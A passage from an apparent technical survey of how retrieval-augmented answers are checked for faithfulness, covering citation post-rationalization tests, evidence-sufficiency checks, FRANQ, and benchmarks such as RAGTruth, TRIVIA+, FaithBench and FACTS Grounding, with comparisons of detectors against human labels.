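Faithfulness scores use a looser meaning of "faithful" than this and don't test the third condition. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a correct citation with no causal role can make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding a short phrase from a model's answer to a different document and asking the question again. If the model then cited the altered document for the same statement, it was probably matching words rather than citing the document it had used. Command R+, a model trained for RAG, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before.

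These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the altered document without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this comparison:

effect of planting = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

Comparing a citation rate with a baseline can completely change the conclusion. When the researchers planted words in documents that an answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited those documents again somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it cited them in every case, because the researchers had chosen only documents that the answer already cited.

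Their main test planted words from the answer in retrieved passages that the answer had not cited, so the citation rate for these passages was zero before the change. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. When the researchers copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the prompt. Citations switched to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three datasets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

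Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the cartoon passage, because it contains the words of the claim after they are planted there. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

Support by coincidence does no harm while the model's memory and the passage agree, but if the document changes, a model that isn't using the passage may keep giving the old answer. An operator can test for this by changing the opening year of Aldmoor Bridge in the passage from 1932 to 1935. A model that relies on the passage should then answer 1935.

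### Questions that the evidence only partly covers

Retrieved passages often answer only part of a question. The model should then answer that part and say that the material doesn't cover the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how models handle such questions and whether a RAGAS score can be used to identify a good response.

The pilot has five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools. Each has a three-part question, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score an applicant needs and whether a 70% average is enough. Each question is tested with six sets of reference material, which cover one, two or all three parts, making 30 cases. Some sets suggest a conclusion they don't support. For example, one says that a visa holder must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same health service entitlement,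 but it doesn't say what the surcharge covers. The model may answer that healthcare is free for the whole family.

An LLM judge gives each part its own verdict:

| Verdict | The material covers this part | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the material only |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds something unsupported |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Doesn't answer |
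| Correct withholding | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Makes a claim anyway |
| Refusal | Either | Declines for safety or policy reasons |

Separate verdicts for withholding address one weakness of the RAGAS ratio by giving a response credit for admitting a gap. An added claim counts against the response even if it is true.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times with a plain prompt, and five times with an added instruction to use only the material and say when it didn't cover something. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the responses, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 later judged them again. Each cell in the table shows the Haiku judge's figure first, then the Sonnet judge's.

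| Model and prompt | Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | Covered parts with an added claim | All parts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.87 / 0.81 |

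With the plain prompt, both models filled most gaps in the material from their own knowledge. Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly stopped this, although Llama then failed to answer 7% of the parts the material did cover. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no".

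Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten responses, each with 30 parts, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first sample, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 parts (kappa 0.89), and both disagreements involved an extra claim that the rules did not yet cover. After Mohammadi added a verdict for such claims, agreement fell to 18 parts in the second sample (kappa 0.45). With clearer rules, Mohammadi agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 parts of the third sample (kappa 0.52) and with the Sonnet judge on 22 (kappa 0.61).

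The Haiku judge and Mohammadi could both easily tell whether a response had answered a part, but had trouble telling whether it had slightly overstated the material. Mohammadi reread their disagreements in the third sample and found three overstated answers that the judge had missed and three close paraphrases that Mohammadi had wrongly marked as added claims.

Mohammadi then ran RAGAS on the first two samples, excluding pure refusals. All 20 remaining responses scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged clean. If a score below 1 counts as a warning, RAGAS matched Mohammadi's judgment on 15 of the 20 responses, the same as a detector that flags everything. No other threshold separated the clean responses from the rest. The pilot's own judge matched Mohammadi's judgment on 19.

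The RAGAS scores were low because the verifier counted advice, arithmetic and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. RAGAS gives no score to a complete refusal, but it scored these responses because they mixed such sentences with ordinary claims. RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its context, so Mohammadi doesn't consider the low scores a flaw in it, but concludes that such a score is unsuitable when the context is deliberately incomplete.

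The choice of judge also affected whether one model looked better than the other. With the plain prompt, Claude Haiku's share of correctly handled parts was 0.10 higher than Llama's under the Haiku judge (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). Under the Sonnet judge, the difference was −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08), which doesn't distinguish the two models. The Sonnet judge found more added claims in both models' answers, with a larger increase for Claude Haiku. The Haiku judge may have favored its own text, but the two models also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations.

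The pilot is small, and Mohammadi wrote all the cases and the rules and was the only person to label responses. Both judges are Anthropic Claude models, and one was also a model under test. The RAGAS result is based on 20 responses, but it is unlikely to be chance because the verdicts show the cause.

### Tests of whether the evidence suffices

Another approach is to check, before the model answers, whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains the information for a definitive, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

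Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, classified 93% of 115 difficult cases correctly. But refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the missing fact in training or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain. This increased the share of given answers that were correct, with maximum gains of 2% to 10% depending on the model and dataset.

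Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, show why the answering model can't be relied on to detect missing evidence. They told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence.

Their own check, RINSE, combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model considers the passages sufficient together. If *h*ᵣ is the raw score for signal *r*, the total for question *q* and evidence *E* is

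*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σᵣ [*h*ᵣ(*q*, *E*) − *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

The term *c*ᵣ corrects for the number of passages, and μᵣ and σᵣ put the three signals on the same scale. Across six datasets, RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7% of pairs. A frontier model given the same task reached 78.4%, and the best of ten earlier methods reached 74.6%. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, so an operator could run it on every query.

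The results of such tests depend on how researchers create the insufficient cases. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993). When people wrote the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage, the same count scored 0.573, close to chance.

A sufficiency check doesn't catch false evidence, because a passage with a wrong but plausible answer counts as sufficient. Instructions to abstain have a similar limit. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placed that passage among four that contained no answer. According to Mohammadi, Setiawan found that an instruction to abstain worked well on small models when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

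### Separate estimates for supported and unsupported claims

If the aim is to find false claims, a checker can use faithfulness as one step instead of the final score. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed such a method, called FRANQ. It estimates the probability that a claim is true as

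P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

FRANQ uses a small verifier called AlignScore to estimate whether the passages support the claim, and gets its other estimates from the model that wrote the answer. For long answers, it uses the probability that the model assigns to the claim's words, with the passages in the prompt if the claim is faithful and without them if it is not. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy if the claim is faithful and a related measure of how much the samples vary if it is not. It then uses labelled examples to convert these scores into probabilities, separately for faithful and unfaithful claims.

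Suppose the verifier gives the claim about two railway lines a 5% chance of being faithful. If the claim has a 90% chance of being true when faithful and a 60% chance when unfaithful, its FRANQ score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.62. A claim absent from the passage can therefore score fairly high if it seems to match what the model learned in training.

The table shows AUC-PR for finding wrong short answers, averaged over four question-answering datasets. "Best alternative" is the strongest method in the comparison other than FRANQ.

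| Model | AlignScore alone | Semantic entropy alone | Best alternative | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.666 | 0.623 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Llama 8B | 0.432 | 0.637 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.376 | 0.466 | 0.474 | 0.496 |

FRANQ finds false answers much better than faithfulness alone, but its lead over the best alternative is below 0.01 on three of the four models. No method did well on long answers, where FRANQ's main version had the highest AUC-PR with two of four models and a best result of 0.173.

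Fadeeva and colleagues also tested false evidence by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. With Llama 3B, AlignScore alone scored 0.659 and FRANQ scored 0.813. For this test, the researchers changed how FRANQ treats faithful claims, using the probability that the model assigns to the answer without the passages. That probability alone scored 0.801, so most of the improvement came from comparing the passage with the model's memory.

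This comparison helps only if the model's memory is more reliable than the documents. If the operator has just updated a policy, the model may assign a low probability to the new, correct answer and a high probability to the old one. FRANQ also needs word probabilities, which not every company provides, and a few hundred labelled claims or answers for calibration.

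## How do both kinds of check perform on answers labelled by people?

On answers labelled by people, a language model that compares an answer with its evidence usually finds errors with fewer false alarms than a sampling check, but both kinds still make many mistakes. In the most direct comparison of the two on RAG answers, no detector reached an F1 of 0.70 on errors that models made naturally.

### RAGTruth

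In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) and had people mark the errors in all 17,790 responses. About a third of the inputs are everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages. The rest are requests to summarize news or to describe a business using structured data and customer reviews.

Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. The two agreed on whether a response contained an error in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact words in 78.8%. They sorted the errors into four types:

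- **Evident conflict:** a clear contradiction, such as a wrong number or name.
- **Subtle conflict:** a change of wording that alters the meaning.
- **Evident baseless information:** an invented detail.
- **Subtle baseless information:** an inference, opinion or common assumption that goes beyond the source.

In one example of evident conflict, the passage gives weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the answer gives weeks 20 to 32. A true claim that isn't in the passage also counts as an error, but it gets an extra mark so that researchers can exclude it.

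Errors appeared in 29.1% of the answers to questions and 68.6% of the business descriptions. The rate also depends heavily on the model. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates on the questions from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. A detector trained on this data might therefore do well partly by recognizing how a weak model writes. The dataset remains important because few others have such detailed labels. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG benchmark its researchers know of with human labels detailed enough to test detection word by word.

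### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues at Amazon built TRIVIA+ to test detectors on longer evidence. Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model, unnamed for legal reasons, wrote its 3,224 answers to questions from five existing datasets. The evidence averages 9,300 characters and reaches 94,000, while the longest context for a RAGTruth question has about 2,800 characters.

The researchers selected questions on which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, so that they would find more errors for the same labelling effort. This makes errors more common than in ordinary use, but the models were not instructed to make them.

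Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (such as "this answer is based on the article"). In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and disagreements went to two more and then another two, so a sentence could receive up to six labels. In the second round, which covered two thirds of the data, the researchers removed the least accurate annotators and collected three labels per sentence. An answer counted as unfaithful if at least one sentence was contradicted or not mentioned, which gave 1,123 unfaithful answers and 2,101 faithful ones.

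Labelling was hard even for trained annotators. After training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and accuracy rose to 89% when two annotators agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people, was 0.46.

### The comparison

Chen and colleagues tested the same detectors on TRIVIA+, Dolly, HaluEval and the question portion of RAGTruth. Dolly has 100 questions with web passages and answers from seven models. HaluEval contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request.

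The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT ran with three samples, once with GPT-4-mini and once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The LLM judge, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the evidence, question and answer and gave one verdict on the whole answer. The table gives F1 for detecting unfaithful answers. Its first row is the score of a detector that flags every answer, calculated from the share of unfaithful answers.

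| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| LLM judge with an optimized prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
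| Mistral 7B trained on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |

On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT scored only slightly higher than a detector that flags everything. On Dolly, every detector scored only slightly higher than that baseline. The two kinds of check had similar scores on TRIVIA+, where SelfCheckGPT with Claude came within 0.02 of the judge.

The figures for SelfCheckGPT and the trained model are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the flagging thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the same answers used for testing. The judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, so it needed no threshold.

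### False alarms

SelfCheckGPT's high recall on RAGTruth came from flagging most of the answers. The number of false alarms follows from the published accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*. If *u* is the share of answers that are unfaithful, then missed errors make up *u*(1 − *R*) of all answers and false alarms make up *uR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together they equal 1 − *A*, so

*u* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

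For SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini, *A* is 0.358, *P* is 0.209 and *R* is 0.938, which gives *u* = 0.178. False alarms make up 63% of all answers and 77% of the faithful ones. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

| Dataset and detector | Precision | Recall | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth: SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.209 | 0.938 | 77% |
| RAGTruth: SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.213 | 0.919 | 73% |
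| RAGTruth: LLM judge | 0.482 | 0.856 | 21% |
| RAGTruth: trained Mistral 7B | 0.644 | 0.700 | 9% |
| TRIVIA+: SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.486 | 0.835 | 47% |
| TRIVIA+: SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.629 | 0.728 | 23% |
| TRIVIA+: LLM judge | 0.601 | 0.821 | 29% |

A different threshold would have reduced the false alarms on RAGTruth, but it would also have missed more errors. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC there was 0.58 or 0.59, so its scores barely separated unfaithful answers from faithful ones at any threshold.

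The samples came from GPT-4-mini and Claude rather than the models that wrote the answers, so a disagreement could simply mean that two models mentioned different things. The test also used only three samples instead of the original twenty. RAGTruth's everyday questions, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound, have many good answers, so harmless disagreement is likely. Many TRIVIA+ questions ask for a specific fact, which probably explains some of SelfCheckGPT's better results there.

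Niu and colleagues had run a test closer to the original method, with three extra samples from the model that wrote each answer and GPT-3.5 as the checker. On the RAGTruth questions, the check had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.58, so it missed 42% of the unfaithful answers. If 18% of the test answers were unfaithful, as the calculation above suggests, it flagged only about 23% of the faithful ones. Using samples from the model that wrote the answer thus seems to reduce false alarms, but the two tests also differ in their checkers and thresholds.

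Judges have improved since that test. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.91 on these questions, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 39% of faithful answers. The corresponding figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later study was 21%. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better models and a more carefully written prompt.

### Errors written on request

All the detectors did well on HaluEval, with F1 between 0.83 and 0.996. The trained Mistral model was almost perfect there but reached only 0.66 to 0.67 on natural errors. When Chen and colleagues mapped the answers with a small entailment model, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a separate region, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the faithful answers. A detector trained on HaluEval can apparently learn to recognize deliberately wrong answers without learning to compare an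 answer with its evidence.

Researchers can also create errors by changing the evidence. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) made half of a 2,000-answer test set unfaithful by replacing retrieved passages with contradictory ones. On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, SelfCheckGPT with ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.871 and a GPT-4o judge reached 0.948. The judge was also faster, taking about 5 seconds per answer compared with 28 for SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was far higher than its 0.58 on RAGTruth, although the number of samples and the models also differed.

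In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat a detector's score as depending on both the detector and the benchmark. They separate three kinds of error because each gives a detector different clues: errors that arise naturally, errors that researchers provoke with a special set-up, and errors that researchers construct. A high score on constructed errors can show that a detector works at all, but it is poor evidence of how many errors the detector will find in a RAG system.

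### Long evidence

On TRIVIA+, every detector had a lower F1 when the evidence was longer than 5,000 characters.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

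Some of this fall comes from a change in how many answers contained errors. Fewer did with long evidence (27.8%) than with short evidence (40.0%), and F1 falls when the target is rarer, even if the detector is just as good. If the judge had kept its overall recall and false-alarm rate at every length, this change alone would have lowered its F1 from 0.73 to 0.64. That is as large as the actual fall, so these results don't show that long evidence made the judge worse.

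For SelfCheckGPT with Claude, the same calculation predicts a fall in F1 from 0.70 to 0.63, but the actual fall was from 0.74 to 0.51. Length, or something that goes with it, did make this check worse. The trained Mistral model may have performed worse because the researchers had to leave the longest 16% of examples out of its training data.

Long evidence can also stop a detector from running. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal attention, ran out of memory on a 95 GB graphics card for 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with a 7B model and 22% with a 13B model.

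### Labels from a language model

LLM detectors can look much better than they are when a language model labels the answers. Chen and colleagues had a model label TRIVIA+ using the judge's prompt, then scored the detectors against both the model's labels and the human ones. The two sets of labels matched on 74.9% of answers.

| Detector | F1 on the model's labels | F1 on human labels |
|---|---|---|
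| LLM judge with three examples | 0.929 | 0.692 |
| LLM judge with an optimized prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.708 | 0.663 |

The judge with three examples used the same prompt as the labelling model, with the examples added, so the two made many of the same mistakes. These shared mistakes counted as correct detections when the judge was scored against the model's labels. Unrelated label errors lowered the judge's measured score instead. Its F1 fell to 0.613 when the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random.

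### Checking claims or whole answers

The judge in the TRIVIA+ test gave one verdict on each answer, so the results don't show how well a RAGAS-style check of separate claims would do. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on four sets of summaries with human labels, including FaithBench, which Vectara built from cases that are hard for detectors.

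To find hard cases, *FaithBench* ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and chose source passages on which the detectors often disagreed. People then labelled the summaries. The original paper covers 660 summaries, and later versions have 750. The best of the 12 detectors it tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a *balanced accuracy* of only 58%. This is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector flags and the share of faithful summaries that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. These low scores are a poor guide to performance on typical summaries, because the selection removed most of the easy ones.

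The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, from the comparison by Tamber and colleagues. For FaithBench, they counted only summaries that most annotators considered clearly faithful or clearly unfaithful.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | Meeting summaries | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RAGAS prompt, by claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS Grounding prompt, whole summary | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
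| MiniCheck 7B, by claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |

With GPT-4o, judging the whole summary was more accurate on average than checking claims with the RAGAS prompt. This may be because errors on individual claims accumulate. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and one rejected claim fails the whole summary, a faithful summary with ten claims has about a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰). HHEM's result for whole summaries on FaithBench should be treated with caution, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which passages went into the dataset.

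Giving the judge model human-labelled examples helped more than any change of prompt. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge works well for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but a live RAG system rarely has human labels for other answers based on the same passages.

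### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding uses LLM judges to rank models by how well they keep to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with the same examples, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether a response contains any unsupported claim. A response also fails if it is too vague to answer the request. A model's score is the average share of its responses that pass.

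The developers compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published percentages imply that people rated 252 faithful and 68 unfaithful, and also imply the following counts.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses rejected | Faithful responses rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
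| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 80.9% |

People had labelled as faithful more than half of the responses that each of the two current judges rejected. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge in the first version, had the highest accuracy of any judge tested, but only because it passed nearly everything and most responses were faithful.

Scores fell between the two versions, probably because the judges became stricter. The top model at launch scored 83.6%. In the second version, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These models are newer than the 2024 leader, so they are unlikely to be that much worse at keeping to a document. The 0.6-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is too small to rank them with confidence, given how often the judges disagree with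 people.

### Recent verifiers

The best results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets assembled by the MiniCheck researchers, have risen only slowly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for the 7B MiniCheck model, 75.9% for GPT-4o and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its own verifier, trained to write out its reasoning before each verdict, reached 78.1% with only a billion parameters. A version trained without reasoning scored 57.5%.

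*GauntletScore* (November 2026) reported an average of 79.5% across datasets. The system scored 90.6% on REVEAL and 87.8% on the RAGTruth portion, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. The average is therefore a poor guide for an operator whose documents resemble ExpertQA.

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested whether detectors work outside their training data. They combined 6,461 human-labelled examples from six datasets and ran seven detectors, some of which mark the unsupported words. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 0.865 for marking unsupported words in RAGTruth's question answers, but 0.354 in biographies. GPT-5-mini, given only a prompt, scored 0.603 and 0.525 respectively. When scored on whole sentences, GPT-5-mini had the highest overall F1, 0.691.

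A trained detector may therefore be the better choice for a system whose answers resemble those in RAGTruth, while a prompted model is safer when the kind of text is unfamiliar or keeps changing.

Scores for marking unsupported words are especially hard to compare across studies. Niu and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.58 rather than 0.865 for a Llama 2 detector of the same design on nearly the same RAGTruth answers, so the two studies must have calculated the score differently. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations and the metric use characters, words, names or whole sentences.

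### The errors that detectors catch and miss

Detectors are best at finding clear contradictions. Niu and colleagues found that their detectors caught a larger share of the evident errors than of the subtle ones. Huang and Lane tested newer detectors and reported that even the most capable one had trouble with subtle unsupported content.

TRIVIA+ separates answers that contradict the evidence from answers that only add something to it.

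| Detector | Contradicted answers caught | Unmentioned answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| LLM judge | 83.2% | 74.1% |
| LLM judge with three examples | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 70.4% |

Every detector caught a larger share of the contradictions than of the unmentioned claims, but the difference was statistically significant only for SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 197 contradicted answers and only 27 whose worst fault was an unmentioned claim, too few to detect a moderate difference. RAGTruth instead has far more baseless additions than contradictions, especially in answers to questions. This may be another reason SelfCheckGPT did so much worse on RAGTruth.

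Partial support is particularly hard to detect. Yu and colleagues tested a monitor that compares a model's internal activations with a numerical representation of the evidence. On questions that require combining several facts, it separated faithful answers from contradicted ones with an AUROC of about 0.99 for all four models tested. When the evidence was on the right topic but incomplete, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86.

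Benign additions, such as true details from general knowledge, cause a different problem because people disagree about whether to count them as errors. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 81% of the clearly unfaithful summaries, 13% of the clearly faithful ones, and 40% of those whose worst fault was a benign addition.

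## How closely do faithfulness scores follow human ratings?

Faithfulness scores follow human ratings fairly closely when the answers range from well supported to mostly invented. They agree less when nearly every answer is faithful, and they usually agree better on a system's average than on a single answer. Yes-or-no tests count how many flags are correct, and the WikiEval test only compared two answers at a time. A graded comparison measures whether answers with higher scores also get higher human ratings, and how far the scores are from the ratings.

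Two more measures are useful here. The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the score and the human rating. *Kendall's tau* takes every pair of items and checks whether both raters put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

### Agreement on single answers

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used RAGAS to compare many configurations of a RAG system. To check the scores, two experts rated the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1, using only the retrieved passages. The questions came from three public question-answering datasets. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and also acted as the RAGAS judge.

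| Measure | Two experts | Expert 1 and RAGAS | Expert 2 and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.771 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.674 | 0.464 | 0.400 |
| Cohen's kappa, with scores split at 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.922 | – |
| Ratings within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | – |
| Ratings within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% | – |
| Mean absolute error | 0.068 | 0.108 | – |

The Pearson correlations are much higher than the values of tau. Pearson correlation gives the most weight to items far from the average, so a few very bad answers can raise it considerably if everyone rates them low. Tau counts every pair equally, including pairs of good answers with almost the same rating. The kappa of 0.922 means RAGAS and the first expert nearly always put an answer on the same side of 0.5. RAGAS could therefore separate mostly supported answers from mostly unsupported ones, but was less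 reliable at ordering answers of similar quality.

With 50 human-rated answers, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.72 to 0.90. Levy and colleagues warn that the sample is also too small to show whether RAGAS ranks configurations as people would. They had faithfulness scores for 122 configurations, more than twice the number of human-rated answers.

The result may not carry over to other judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for 80 of the study's answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with GPT-5.1's, and Claude Opus 4.7's scores for 220 examples had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. These are lower than GPT-5.1's correlations with the experts, but the samples differ. The average score in the sample of 80 was above 0.86, so the answers probably varied less in quality, which tends to lower a correlation.

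### When nearly every answer is faithful

A *ceiling effect* occurs when most ratings are at the top of the scale. The average error can then be small even if every bad answer gets a high faithfulness score.

Rehman and colleagues tested their R version of RAGAS in three experiments with 30 questions each. The sources were an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, split them into statements and judged each statement. Two people then labelled the same statements, so the comparison tests how well the model judged the statements but not how well it split the answers.

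The table compares the scores for whole answers, except in the last column, which gives the judge's agreement with people on single statements. The fifth column shows the error from giving every answer a score of 1. This error equals 1 minus the human average, since no human score can exceed 1.

| Source | Human average | RAGAS average | Mean absolute error | Error if every answer scores 1 | Kappa for statements |
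|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.155 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 0.952 | 0.983 | 0.064 | 0.048 | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 0.906 | 0.889 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.30 |

A program that always gives the maximum score has a smaller error than RAGAS in all three experiments. A mean absolute error of 0.06 to 0.16 is therefore weak evidence that the scores track faithfulness.

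The policy brief has the smallest error but the worst agreement on statements. Its published figures imply that each annotator marked about 11 of the 175 statements as unsupported, while the judge marked one, which neither annotator marked. The judge still agreed with the annotators on 93% of statements because both marked nearly all of them as supported.

Rehman and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the small number of unsupported statements. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two annotators labelled the same statements and had kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other. The annotators often agreed on which statements were unsupported, but the judge seldom flagged the same ones.

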